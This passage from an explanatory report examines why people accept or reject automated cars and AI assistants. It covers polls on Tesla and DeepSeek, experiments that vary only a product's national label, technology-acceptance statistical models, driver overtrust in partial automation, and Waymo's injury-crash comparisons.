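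In December 2025 a California judge ruled that Tesla had marketed Autopilot deceptively, according to a letter from Senator Markey's office. Hawkins reports that when the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report asked about the ruling in March 2026, 81% of respondents agreed that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" were misleading, and 63% thought that owners using Full Self-Driving were not paying attention. The 81% may be somewhat inflated, because it is easy to agree with a judge. These complaints are about how Tesla sells its cars and how people use them, and someone could hold them without having any opinion about Musk.

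The same poll's figures on Tesla's robotaxis are harder to use, because pollsters first showed people Tesla's crash record beside Waymo's. After seeing it, 87% were concerned about the safety of Tesla's robotaxis, 72% had less confidence in the company, and 69% were less likely to consider riding in one. These answers show how people react to bad crash data, and people might have reacted the same way if the two companies' names had been swapped. To measure the effect of Tesla's name, the pollsters could have shown half the sample the same crash record without saying whose it was.

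Sales suggest that some people do act on a dislike of Tesla. In July 2025 its European registrations were more than 40% lower than a year earlier, even though registrations of all battery-electric cars rose by 34%, CleanTechnica reports. Full Self-Driving can't have put these buyers off, because Tesla did not yet have approval to offer it in Europe, and Musk blamed the weak sales on not having it there. Politics is a more obvious explanation, but Tesla's models were also getting old and faced more competition, some of it from Chinese carmakers.

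### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose AI assistant became popular around the world in January 2025. Governments reacted within days. Italy's data-protection authority blocked the company from processing Italians' data after DeepSeek replied that European law didn't apply to it. Australia banned the assistant from government devices on security grounds. South Korea's regulator suspended new downloads and later found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without their consent. In June 2025 Berlin's data-protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to consider removing the app, because DeepSeek had not shown that Germans' data would be protected to European standards in China.

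The European and South Korean regulators objected mainly to where the data went and whose law governed it. That concern can be separated from who made the model, because DeepSeek lets anyone download its models and run them. DeepSeek's own app sends users' questions to China, but people can use the same model on an American company's servers without sending their questions there.

Many users seem to distinguish between a model made in China and one hosted there. The consultancy Artificial Analysis surveyed more than 1,000 users worldwide, and 71% of the Americans and 87% of the EU respondents were willing to use Chinese models. But more than half in both places would only use models hosted outside China, according to Jiang's *US and European users open to Chinese AI models like DeepSeek*. If those Americans are part of the 71%, then 29% were unwilling to use a Chinese model at all, more than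 50% would use one only if it were hosted elsewhere, and fewer than 21% would accept one hosted in China. For the second group, server location seems to matter more than the developer's nationality. But people who answer an AI consultancy's survey probably know more about hosting than the average user, who might not see why it matters.

### Changing only the label

Experiments can test the maker's effect directly by giving everyone the same product under different names. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) did this in *The persuasive power of large language models*, with 403 American adults in April 2026. Half read about "DiscoveryAI" from a new American company and half about "ZhengheAI" from a new Chinese one. Participants rated their trust in the AI they had read about and then debated with it for three rounds, but both AIs were really OpenAI's GPT-4o.

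The Chinese label lowered what the researchers call human-like trust, which covers whether the assistant seems honest and caring about people's well-being. It made no difference to trust in how well the assistant worked. This matches Lee and See's distinction between trust in a system's purpose and trust in its performance.

The effect was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the American group would report more trust than a randomly chosen person from the Chinese group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the label did nothing. The experiment may overstate the effect in ordinary life, where people who don't notice where a product comes from still use it, because Liu and colleagues dropped 40 people who had failed checks on their memory of the material, including the assistant's name and country.

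Lower trust also didn't make people harder to persuade. The assistant argued against each person's view and moved people an average of about 10 points towards its position on a 100-point scale, with no clear difference between the labels. One of the two topics was government surveillance, where a Chinese label might have been expected to matter. But nobody was asked to share personal data, so the experiment can't show whether people would confide less in a Chinese assistant.

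In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each, in which someone shared the user's conversations with an organisation. The scenarios varied the organisation, its location, its purpose and whether the user had consented, among other details. Users rated their concern from 0 to 100.

Placing the recipient in China instead of the United States raised concern by 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.6 points to a rise of 2.2. By comparison, concern rose by 2.4 points if the user was never told about the collection and by 2.3 if identifying details were left in. (The study also had users rate how appropriate the sharing was, but the published figures for China there are identical to those for a big technology company, which looks like a copying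 error.)

At face value, this means that Americans care about how a recipient gets their conversations but hardly care whether it is Chinese. That is hard to reconcile with the politics of the past two years. The effect of China may have been small because people who read 30 near-identical scenarios begin to skim and can miss a single word. All the effects were small, even that of consent, which is consistent with skimming. Another possible reason is that average concern was already 67 out of 100, so people who object to any sharing of their conversations had less room to raise their rating when the recipient was Chinese.

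Chinese users often prefer the Chinese product. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 people in China who had used both Chinese and foreign assistants. On a five-point scale of emotional trust, which included willingness to share one's feelings and work with the assistant, DeepSeek scored 3.44 and ChatGPT 3.18. The gap was 0.43 among people with high trust in the government's handling of AI and 0.09 among those with low trust. The products differ and ChatGPT is hard to reach from China, so the survey doesn't isolate the effect of the product's nationality. Still, if the gap came from quality alone, it wouldn't obviously depend on what users think of their government.

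In Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?*, an office worker in Shanghai gave a more practical reason. "I prefer my data to stay inside the country," she said, because as a citizen she could seek protection if something went wrong, but she wouldn't know whom to call about a leak in the United States. People who prefer a domestic maker can therefore have a real concern about privacy. Berlin's commissioner made much the same point about Germans and DeepSeek.

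### Is privacy the real reason?

Someone who dislikes China or Musk may find it easier to tell an interviewer that they are worried about data privacy, because that is a respectable reason to reject a car. They may also believe it, since people who dislike a company tend to expect the worst from it in every way.

One experiment shows that answers about privacy can shift with national feeling. In *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, Lee, Larsen and Wu reminded some Chinese internet users of their country's technological rivalry with the United States, which made them more willing to share personal data. The reminder contained no information about how safe their data was, so their answers about privacy must at least partly reflect something other than safety.

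Tesla's cars have cabin cameras and keep detailed logs, but the published survey questions about Tesla cover Musk, crashes and product names, so people had no chance to say that they minded the cameras. Pollsters do ask directly about privacy in Chinese cars, and most people say they are concerned. This difference may come more from the pollsters' choice of questions than from buyers' views.

A better survey would vary the maker and the data collection separately. Researchers could describe one of four cars to each respondent, with the same price and quality, and ask whether they would refuse it. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

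| Share who refuse | Car sends data to its maker | Car sends no data |
|---|---|---|
| American maker | 30% | 20% |
| Chinese maker | 60% | 45% |

When the cars send data, 30 percentage points more people refuse the Chinese one, and the gap is still 25 points when they don't. So data collection explains only 5 of the 30 points, whatever reason people give. If the bottom-right figure were 20% instead of 45%, there would be no gap when the cars don't send data, and privacy would explain all 30 points. Adding a South Korean maker would help to show whether the remaining gap is about China or about foreign cars in general.

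*Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services* (Lee and Yang, 2026) is a similar registered experiment on AI assistants that varies the type of provider, the assistant's abilities and the price. But it compares private companies with public institutions, and its registered summary doesn't mention data handling.

Any such survey is weakened by its need for respondents to believe that the car sends no data, because people who distrust a maker are the least likely to believe it. Pollsters had the same difficulty when they asked about a "100 percent safe" robotaxi. It is hard to prove to customers that a car sends no data without removing its antenna in front of them.

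With an AI model, researchers could test whether people reject a product for reasons other than where their data goes. They could put a small DeepSeek model and a small American one on the same laptop, turn off the internet connection so that neither company could receive anything, and let people choose which to use for a private question. Some people would probably still avoid DeepSeek, perhaps because they expect censored answers about China.

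## How much each reason weighs: statistical models of acceptance

To weigh people's reasons for rejecting automated cars, researchers usually ask respondents how useful, enjoyable and risky such a car would be, how much they trust it, and whether they intend to use one. They then calculate how well each of the other answers predicts that intention. Because they rarely ask for reasons directly, respondents don't have to know, or admit, which reason was decisive.

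### The Technology Acceptance Model and UTAUT2

Many of these calculations start from the Technology Acceptance Model, which Davis introduced in 1985 to explain whether people would use new computer systems, according to *Examining the effect of moderating variables on autonomous public van acceptance model*. It has two main ingredients, perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use:

Intention = *b*₁ × usefulness + *b*₂ × ease of use + error

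The error is whatever the two ingredients fail to predict.

The Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT) has a longer list. Its second version, UTAUT2, predicts intention from usefulness, ease of use, enjoyment, value for money, habit, social influence (whether people who matter to the respondent approve) and support (whether the respondent would have the knowledge and help they need). The equation has the same form with seven terms:

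Intention = *b*₁ × usefulness + *b*₂ × ease of use + *b*₃ × enjoyment + *b*₄ × value for money + *b*₅ × habit + *b*₆ × social influence + *b*₇ × support + error

None of the seven is a fear, which is awkward for a product that frightens many people. Researchers have therefore added trust and perceived risk, and some have split the risk into safety and privacy, as *Top-down norms and psychological empowerment* describes. In one common version, risk lowers trust and trust raises intention:

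Trust = *c*₁ × usefulness − *c*₂ × safety risk − *c*₃ × privacy risk + error

Intention = *b*₁ × usefulness + *b*₂ × trust + error

Each multiplier is a path coefficient. Researchers usually measure every score in standard deviations so that they can compare the coefficients. If usefulness has a coefficient of 0.38, someone who finds the car one standard deviation more useful than average, and is average in every other way, should have an intention 0.38 standard deviations above average. If intentions follow a bell curve, that is about the 65th percentile.

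A coefficient reflects differences between people, so it can miss a worry that everyone shares. If every respondent were equally afraid of hacking, that fear would have a coefficient of zero, because it couldn't separate those who would ride from those who wouldn't. A low coefficient for privacy could therefore mean that hardly anyone cares about it or that nearly everyone cares equally. The second explanation is plausible in London, where 73% have little or no trust in robotaxi companies to handle their data.

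### What earlier studies add up to

*What drives people to use automated vehicles?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis, combined the results of 36 studies using a version of the Technology Acceptance Model that adds trust and perceived risk. Trust contributed most to acceptance, followed by usefulness, perceived risk and ease of use. Trust also came first in every subgroup, whether the researchers divided the studies by region, respondents' age or how much of the driving the car did.

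Perceived risk was a less consistent predictor of acceptance, remaining statistically significant only in American samples, among middle-aged people, and for fully automated cars. But a result can be significant in one subgroup and not in another just because the first had more respondents. The three subgroups may also overlap, for example if American researchers asked about fully automated cars more often than others did.

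In *Early bird catches the worm!*, Gopinath and Narayanamurthy (2022) covered 65 studies with 37,076 participants in total. They identified six critical influences on the intention to use automated cars: usefulness, attitude, trust, safety, enjoyment and social influence. Privacy is not among them. The result for attitude isn't very informative, because it only shows that people who like the idea of the car also intend to use it.

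*User acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (Chen, Slade and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these reviews, combined 107 studies with 20 in-depth interviews. Usefulness and trust still mattered, but ease of use had only a weak effect. Chen and colleagues also describe loss of autonomy and loss of personal control as critical influences, which the standard models leave out. The finding about control fits the forecasting experiments in which people used an imperfect algorithm more when they could adjust its results.

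Chen and colleagues add a third new influence, informational social influence, which means that people treat what others do or say as evidence. Wuhan's robotaxi users seem to do this. More than 76% of Cai and Wang's respondents agreed that seeing more people use the taxis increased their trust, though these respondents agreed with most of the survey's statements.

The studies behind these averages differ a good deal. Wiefel (2020), in *What Matters Most*, found that results shifted with almost every design choice she examined, including the country, the level of automation and whether respondents would own the car. Trust is also not the strongest influence in every study. Park, Kim and Moon (2025), in *Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?*, surveyed 2,000 South Koreans in 2019 and included trust in their model, but the influences they single out are knowledge, image, perceived risk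 and whether people would accept the cars if they were taxi drivers. However, their trust question was about AI-based robot technology in general, and someone may trust robots in general but not a particular car, or the reverse.

Privacy may be missing from these conclusions partly because few researchers measure it. *An investigation of perceived risk dimensions in acceptability of shared autonomous vehicles* (Abbasi, Mamdoohi and colleagues, 2024) lists 16 earlier studies of perceived risk in automated cars. Thirteen measured the risk that the car would perform badly, and only six measured the risk to data.

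### Seventeen countries without a privacy question

The biggest single analysis also leaves privacy out. Saravanos (2026), in *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles*, applied UTAUT2 to 18,603 drivers in 17 countries, who had answered an online survey for L3Pilot, an EU-funded project on conditional automation (Level 3). The survey had no suitable questions on value for money or habit, so the model has five main ingredients:

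| Influence on intention | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.382 | 0.382 |
| Social influence | 0.331 | 0.825 |
| Enjoyment | 0.185 | 0.352 |
| Ease of use | 0.054 | 0.097 |
| Support | 0.028 | 0.277 |

The total effect includes indirect effects through other factors. The total for social influence is so large because it rests on the assumption that other people's approval also makes the car seem more useful, more enjoyable and better supported, each of which raises intention. If instead people who already like the car imagine that their friends would like it too, the true effect of social influence would be much smaller than 0.825.

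Age, gender and experience with driver aids hardly mattered, with coefficients between −0.03 and 0.03. The model accounted for 82.7% of the variation in intention.

Privacy could explain more than the remaining 17.3%. Someone who hates being tracked may rate the car as less useful and less enjoyable, and part of their worry about privacy would then be counted under usefulness and enjoyment. Saravanos warns that the data contain no direct measure of privacy, cybersecurity or cost, and that the results don't show any of these to be unimportant.

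The model doesn't include trust either. In *User Acceptance of AI in Transport*, Nordhoff, Calvert and colleagues added trust in another analysis of L3Pilot data, from 9,339 drivers in nine countries. Trust had a direct effect of 0.245, smaller than the effects of usefulness (0.360) and social influence (0.297). Nordhoff and colleagues call the effect small and contrast it with the common belief that trust is one of the strongest influences.

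The way they measured trust may partly explain the low figure, as they say themselves. They began with four statements and kept the two that worked best statistically, "I would be suspicious of conditionally automated cars" and "I would feel hesitant about using a conditionally automated car", both scored in reverse. They dropped "I would trust conditionally automated cars". The trust score in the model therefore measures an absence of suspicion and hesitation, which may be related to trust but isn't quite the same thing.

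### Privacy risk and safety risk in the same model

To compare privacy with safety, a model has to include both. Abbasi and colleagues surveyed 723 adults in Tehran in 2021 about a driverless car that passengers would share with strangers, and divided perceived risk into six kinds. "Security risk" can serve as the measure of privacy concerns, since its statements are about stolen data, excessive collection and unauthorised use. The statements under "physical risk" are about harm and harassment by other passengers rather than crashes. The worry that the car might not drive safely comes under "performance risk", along with bad routing and misuse.

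The table gives each risk's total effect on intention, its effect on trust, and the part of its effect that passes through trust:

| Risk, by what the statements describe | Total effect on intention | Effect on trust | Effect on intention through trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproval by family and others | −0.520 | −0.329 | −0.155 |
| Poor or unsafe performance | −0.292 | −0.889 | −0.418 |
| Wasted time | −0.205 | −0.183 | −0.086 |
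| Harm from other passengers | −0.111 | −0.152 | −0.071 |
| Misuse of personal data | −0.086 | −0.123 | −0.058 |
| Cost | −0.077 | −0.106 | −0.050 |

The last column is the product of two coefficients. A person who is one standard deviation more worried about their data has 0.123 standard deviations less trust, and each standard deviation of trust goes with 0.470 standard deviations of intention. The effect of data worry on intention through trust is therefore −0.123 × 0.470 = −0.058.

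That is a very small effect. If the standard deviation of intention were one point on the five-point scale, a person who became one standard deviation more worried about their data would score about 0.06 points lower. The coefficient of −0.123 is also uncertain. It is significant only at the 10% level, which means that even if data worries had no effect on trust, chance could produce a coefficient at least this large in up to one survey in ten.

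The total effect of unsafe or poor performance is about 3.4 times that of misuse of data (0.292 against 0.086), but the exact ratio isn't reliable. A risk's direct effect and its effect through trust should add up to roughly its total effect, and for five of the six risks the difference is no more than about 0.025. For performance, the direct effect of −0.038 and the effect through trust of −0.418 add up to −0.456, well beyond the total of −0.292. On that basis, the ratio would be nearly five. The model probably doesn't fully separate the effect of performance from those of the other risks, because people who worried about performance also tended to worry about data, other passengers and what their families would think.

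In Abbasi and colleagues' model, data worries had an estimated effect on intention of −0.058 through trust and −0.038 directly, so about two fifths of the estimated effect bypassed trust. Because the direct effect stopped being significant once trust was in the model, they conclude that trust "fully mediates" the effect, meaning that data worries affect intention only by lowering trust. But the sample of 723 was too small to tell whether the direct effect was real.

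The two trust questions also favour performance over privacy. One asked whether people could trust the service overall, and the other whether they trusted it to be safe and reliable in severe weather. Someone who thinks the car drives well but the company sells everyone's travel history would still give a high answer to the weather question. Privacy might well have had a larger effect if there had been a question about trusting the company.

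Social risk, at the top of the table, has a similar problem. One of the two statements used to measure it was "People dislike SAVWRS; I believe that their opinion is right" (SAVWRS is the shared service). Agreeing with this comes close to saying you don't want to use the service, so the answer unsurprisingly predicts intention.

### What the 2019 study found about privacy

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2019) had earlier tested safety risk and privacy risk in a model of conditional automation, using a survey of 216 people. Later researchers often cite this study but don't always describe it correctly. Yin, Cherchi and colleagues write in *The roles of perceived personal safety and perceived vehicle safety* that it found that both risks affect acceptance through trust. Abbasi and colleagues also cite it as agreeing with their own result for data worries.

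The original abstract, in *The roles of initial trust and perceived risk in public's acceptance*, mentions privacy risk in the hypothesis but not in the results. It reports that trust could be raised by making the car more useful and reducing its safety risk. The paper's highlights also list only safety risk as having an effect through trust. Researchers who had confirmed the privacy part of their hypothesis would be unlikely to omit it from both places, so the later papers appear to have reported the study's hypothesis as its finding.

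This is only weak evidence that privacy doesn't matter. As a rough rule, a survey of 216 people can't distinguish a coefficient smaller than about 0.13 from zero (1.96 divided by the square root of 216). In Tehran, the effect of data worries on trust was 0.123, so a study the size of Zhang and colleagues' could easily have missed it. The two results are compatible, and both suggest that privacy risk weighs less than safety risk when people think about an automated car. Researchers have to estimate the weight of privacy separately for an AI assistant, which has no brakes that could fail. Some have applied the same models to voice assistants.

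### Which way the effects run

Drawing an arrow from trust to intention doesn't show that trust comes first. Suppose trust and perceived risk have a correlation of −0.5. A model in which risk reduces trust gives a coefficient of −0.5, and so does a model in which trust reduces perceived risk. Both fit equally well, so the researcher has to choose the direction on other grounds.

Researchers disagree about which factors influence which. Abbasi and colleagues put risk before trust and acknowledge that others do the reverse. Nordhoff and colleagues note that in some studies trust makes the car seem useful, while in others usefulness creates trust. In their own model, usefulness predicts enjoyment, with a coefficient of 0.852. Saravanos, using data from the same project, has enjoyment predicting usefulness, with a coefficient of 0.389.

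The weights also differ between studies. In Nordhoff, Louw and colleagues (2020), *Using the UTAUT2 model to explain public acceptance*, enjoyment was the strongest predictor of intention. In the later nine-country analysis, its direct effect was 0.058, close to zero. The studies differed in some of their countries, in their questions and in the other variables in their models, and Nordhoff and colleagues point to such differences in design as the likely cause. People are very unlikely to have stopped caring about enjoyment in so short a time.

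A larger model can sometimes help to show which of two factors influences the other. Yin and colleagues asked 509 people in Newcastle and 544 in Toronto to choose repeatedly between an automated taxi and one with a driver, at varying fares and waiting times. Once trust was in the model, perceived safety had no significant direct effect on the choice, which fits the idea that safety affects the choice through trust. When they put trust before safety instead, personal safety, meaning safety from crime, was no longer significant. They take this as support for the original order. It is some support, but all the answers came from one survey, and none of the models they tried allowed general enthusiasm for automated taxis to influence both trust and choices.

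The Newcastle design does allow a comparison between trust and money. If the model used fares in pounds, the results imply that one more point of trust on a five-point scale was worth about £4.90 in fare (2.190 ÷ 0.446). This figure is easier to interpret than a fraction of a standard deviation, though participants did not actually pay the fares.

Most studies are even further from measuring behaviour. *Users' acceptance of private automated vehicles* reviewed 35 articles, and 31 of the studies used self-reported measures of acceptance. In Nordhoff and colleagues' nine-country survey, 31% agreed that their next car would be conditionally automated if one was available. BMW has since dropped its Level 3 option for lack of demand. The comparison is loose, because the survey described a more capable car than BMW's and didn't mention the €6,000 price. Still, people can easily agree with a statement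 about their next car when they aren't buying one.

Trust can also appear to matter less when the outcome is something other than intention to use. *Wait or cross?* (2026) modelled which gaps pedestrians accept when crossing in front of lines of automated trucks. Trust in the trucks had no direct effect on the gaps people accepted (−0.02). But people who trusted the trucks more perceived less risk, and perceived risk was strongly related to the gaps they accepted.

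### One attitude under several names

People who like the idea of an automated car tend to say it would be useful, it would be fun, their friends would approve, and they would trust it. These answers may reflect four separate beliefs or a single favourable feeling.

de Winter and Nordhoff (2022), in *Acceptance of conditionally automated cars*, examined this with the L3Pilot survey in 17 countries. A single "general acceptance factor" explained 55% of the variation in people's answers, according to *Supplementary data for the paper Acceptance of conditionally automated cars* (2022). They recommend that researchers check whether their concepts are really distinct. Aasvik, Ulleberg and Hagenzieker (2025), in *Exploring the general acceptance factor for shared automated vehicles*, used a similar factor for 1,902 Norwegians. It combined 14 statements, with trust and utility at its centre, but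 also covered safety, enjoyment and even climate action. They note that not all research supports the idea of a single factor.

Saravanos's figures point to the same conclusion. He tested whether the survey's concepts were distinct using a ratio that approaches 1 when answers to questions about two different concepts correlate as strongly as answers to questions about the same concept. Usefulness and intention scored 0.966, social influence and intention 0.950, and enjoyment and intention 0.924, all above a strict limit of 0.90. The model explains 82.7% of the variation in intention, but that is less impressive if its main predictors measure almost the same thing as intention. A simpler linear model without the theory's chain of effects also predicted people's answers slightly better.

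A general attitude alone can produce convincing coefficients. Suppose it accounts for 55% of the variation in each of three scores (trust, usefulness and intention), and nothing else connects them. Any two scores then have a correlation of 0.55. If a researcher predicts intention from trust and usefulness, each gets a coefficient of 0.55 ÷ (1 + 0.55), or about 0.35, even though neither affects intention. This is larger than the 0.245 that Nordhoff and colleagues found for trust, and about the same as their 0.360 for usefulness.

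A good fit can't rule this out, because rival theories also tend to fit well. In a comparison cited by *Preferred Sources of Information, Knowledge, and Acceptance of Automated Vehicle Systems*, the Technology Acceptance Model, UTAUT and a third theory each explained at least 71% of the variation in people's intention to use two driver aids. Poorly written survey questions can make the overlap worse. *Empirical evidence of bias in public acceptance of autonomous vehicles*, a review of 91 surveys, reports that only half presented their questionnaires, and rates most of those as biased by faults such as leading questions.

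Worries about data may be partly separate from this general attitude. The L3Pilot survey didn't measure these worries, so it can't show whether they are. In Tehran, worry about data correlated at 0.63 with worry about performance, so some people could have one worry without the other. The American survey by Lee and Hess also suggests some independence, because different groups worried about safety and about privacy.

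Random assignment avoids the problem of a shared attitude, because chance decides who gets which treatment. Aasvik and colleagues showed people a future self-driving bus and randomly varied the details, including whether it had a steward on board. None of the variations changed people's general acceptance. This is surprising, since so many people in other surveys want a human to be able to step in, but an illustration and a short text may not have been enough to make the steward feel real. More agreeable and open people did score higher on acceptance, so a stable personality trait could raise both trust and intention without one causing the other.

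Zhang and colleagues' 2021 synthesis suggests that building trust could be the most useful way to increase acceptance. That may be right, and trust very likely has some effect on whether people get into a driverless car. But nearly all of the evidence comes from comparing people who already trust the cars with people who don't, so it doesn't show whether increasing a person's trust would make that person more willing to use one. Some people may say they trust the cars and would use them simply because they like the idea of them. An advertising campaign could then increase the trust these people report without making them more willing to use the cars.

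## Whether trust in automated cars matches their performance

Building trust helps only where people trust a car too little. Many drivers trust partial automation to do more than it can. Most Americans doubt robotaxis, even though Waymo's cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

### Treating partial automation as self-driving

AAA's 2023 survey found that 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive unsupervised. Nearly one driver in ten believed they could buy a car that would drive itself while they slept, Automotive Fleet reports. No such car was on sale. The beliefs of people who use these systems matter more, because a mistaken belief about Autopilot does little harm if the person doesn't have it.

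The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group that insurers fund, surveyed about 600 regular users of three partial automation systems. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) gives the share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving:

| System | Comfortable treating the car as self-driving | Hands-free driving allowed |
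|---|---|---|
| Super Cruise (Cadillac) | 53% | Yes, for extended periods |
| Autopilot (Tesla) | 42% | No |
| ProPILOT Assist (Nissan and Infiniti) | 12% | No |

All three systems require the driver to watch the road, so the differences must come from something else. The name may be one cause. IIHS asked more than 2,000 drivers about five such names, and "Autopilot" in particular made them think they could look away and let their minds wander, according to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems*. But Super Cruise has a tamer name than Autopilot, and more of its users are overconfident. Its advertisements showed drivers clapping along to a song, and being allowed to take their hands off the wheel may make drivers think the car needs less supervision.

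ProPILOT Assist also stays on when the driver nudges the steering, while Super Cruise and Autopilot stop or suspend their lane-centring. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* suggests that this shared control keeps drivers more prepared to step in. Most Super Cruise and Autopilot users were men, while ProPILOT users were more evenly split between men and women, so the survey can't show how much of the gap is due to design.

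Being "comfortable" treating a car as self-driving could mean anything from glancing at a text message to taking a nap. But some users clearly relied on the automation too much. Many users reported having to take over suddenly when the automation did something unexpected, and some of them had been doing something they weren't supposed to at the time.

Users in another survey described themselves as much more careful. Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues analysed 1,137 responses in *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* (2021), though only about 640 people answered most of the attitude questions. Of these, 77% agreed that they could trust their car, and 88% agreed that they monitored it most of the time. Only 1% said they rarely watched the road, and another 1% said they slept.

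High trust isn't overtrust if the car's performance justifies it. In a study by Nordhoff and colleagues, about 89% of users trusted their car to keep its speed and distance, while 72% trusted it to stay centred in its lane, so they didn't trust the car equally with every task. But the researchers recruited them at Tesla charging stations, in owners' clubs and among Toyota employees, so they may not be typical, and some may not have admitted to sleeping at the wheel.

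About 81% of the surveyed drivers agreed that they used their partly automated car because it helped them arrive more safely, but they may have been wrong about the automation. IIHS found that partial automation in the BMW and Nissan cars it studied added no safety benefit beyond features such as automatic emergency braking. Its president, David Harkey, compared partial automation to power windows and heated seats. Many of the surveyed drivers' cars probably had emergency braking too, so the drivers could have been safer in them but mistaken about which feature protected them.

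### What drivers do after a month

Researchers have also observed drivers instead of asking them. In one study of Volvo's Pilot Assist, drivers were more than twice as likely to disengage from driving after a month as at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). The Star's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024) reports a later study in which 29 Volvo drivers were distracted 30% of the time they used the system.

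In a companion study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered about 12,000 miles with Autopilot and triggered 3,858 warnings to pay attention, roughly one every three miles.

The warnings are an imperfect measure of attention. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, Autopilot at the time checked only for force on the steering wheel. It would warn a driver who watched the road with her hands in her lap, but not one who read his messages and tugged the wheel now and then. Harkey complains that people learned from the system to treat nudging the wheel as paying attention.

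The 14 drivers averaged about 860 miles each, far too few to show whether Autopilot is safe. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates are involved in about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. Even at ten times that rate, about 97% of drivers would get through 860 miles without an injury crash, so a month without one makes a system feel safe whether or not it is.

### Waymo's crash record

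Robotaxis have a much better safety record than partial automation, at least when Waymo runs them. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company compares its injury crashes per million miles with those of human drivers:

| Area | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
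| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's rate varies little between cities, while the human rate varies widely. San Francisco has a bigger reduction than Los Angeles mainly because its human benchmark is much higher.

Waymo builds the benchmark from police records of crashes involving ordinary passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because dense streets have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. For both its own cars and human drivers, it counts any crash in which someone was hurt, regardless of who was at fault.

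The last adjustment is the easiest to dispute. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles (3.77 × 0.68, if police records hold 68% of injury crashes), and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. For crashes with a serious injury or death, Waymo makes no such adjustment and reports a 95% reduction.

The benchmark covers all drivers, including drunk, sleepy and distracted ones, so Waymo's advantage over a careful driver may be smaller than 82%. But to match Waymo, that driver would have to be in 82% fewer injury crashes than average, and Shariff and colleagues found that people tend to overrate their own driving. A passenger might prefer a comparison with taxi drivers, but Waymo says there is no public data for one.

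Waymo's cars are also newer than most, but their age explains little of the difference. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re, they had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

Waymo designed this analysis and benefits from the result, but it must report its crashes to NHTSA, and it publishes the list of cases so that others can check the count. The mileage is harder to check because companies don't have to disclose it. But Waymo's injury rate would equal the human benchmark only if its cars had driven about 48 million miles instead of the 271 million it reports. An exaggeration that large would be hard to hide in a business that gives more than half a million rides a week.

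Independent research also found that Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than human drivers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, examined federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 for IIHS. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside on a driveway, so the researchers read the descriptions and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rate as 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

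The two analyses agree less closely on individual cities. IIHS found only 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. IIHS's city figures include crashes without injuries, and Waymo adjusts for the streets its cars use, so the two sets of figures needn't match, but the differences suggest that "82%" is more precise than the evidence allows. IIHS also relied on Waymo's mileage data.

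Other drivers seem to cause many of the remaining crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

This record covers only Waymo. Teoh and colleagues also found 50 Cruise crashes and 10 crashes by Zoox, another robotaxi company, that were serious enough to report, but without mileage nobody can calculate crash rates for either company. If someone who distrusts "driverless cars" is thinking of Zoox, there is no comparable rate to check that distrust against.

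### What the crash rate leaves out

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because its cars have driven too few miles on freeways. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it (Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). California's motor-vehicle regulator called Waymo's driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred it.

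Nobody was hurt, and Waymo says the construction-zone incident involved no collision, so these events wouldn't count as injury crashes even if the comparison covered freeways. Incidents in which robotaxis block ambulances or intersections rarely appear in crash data either, as Hawkins (2026) points out in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*. A car could therefore have an excellent injury record and still delay an ambulance.

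Deaths are too rare to compare separately. At the US average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered, which is so few that luck would affect the comparison too much. Waymo instead combines deaths with serious injuries.

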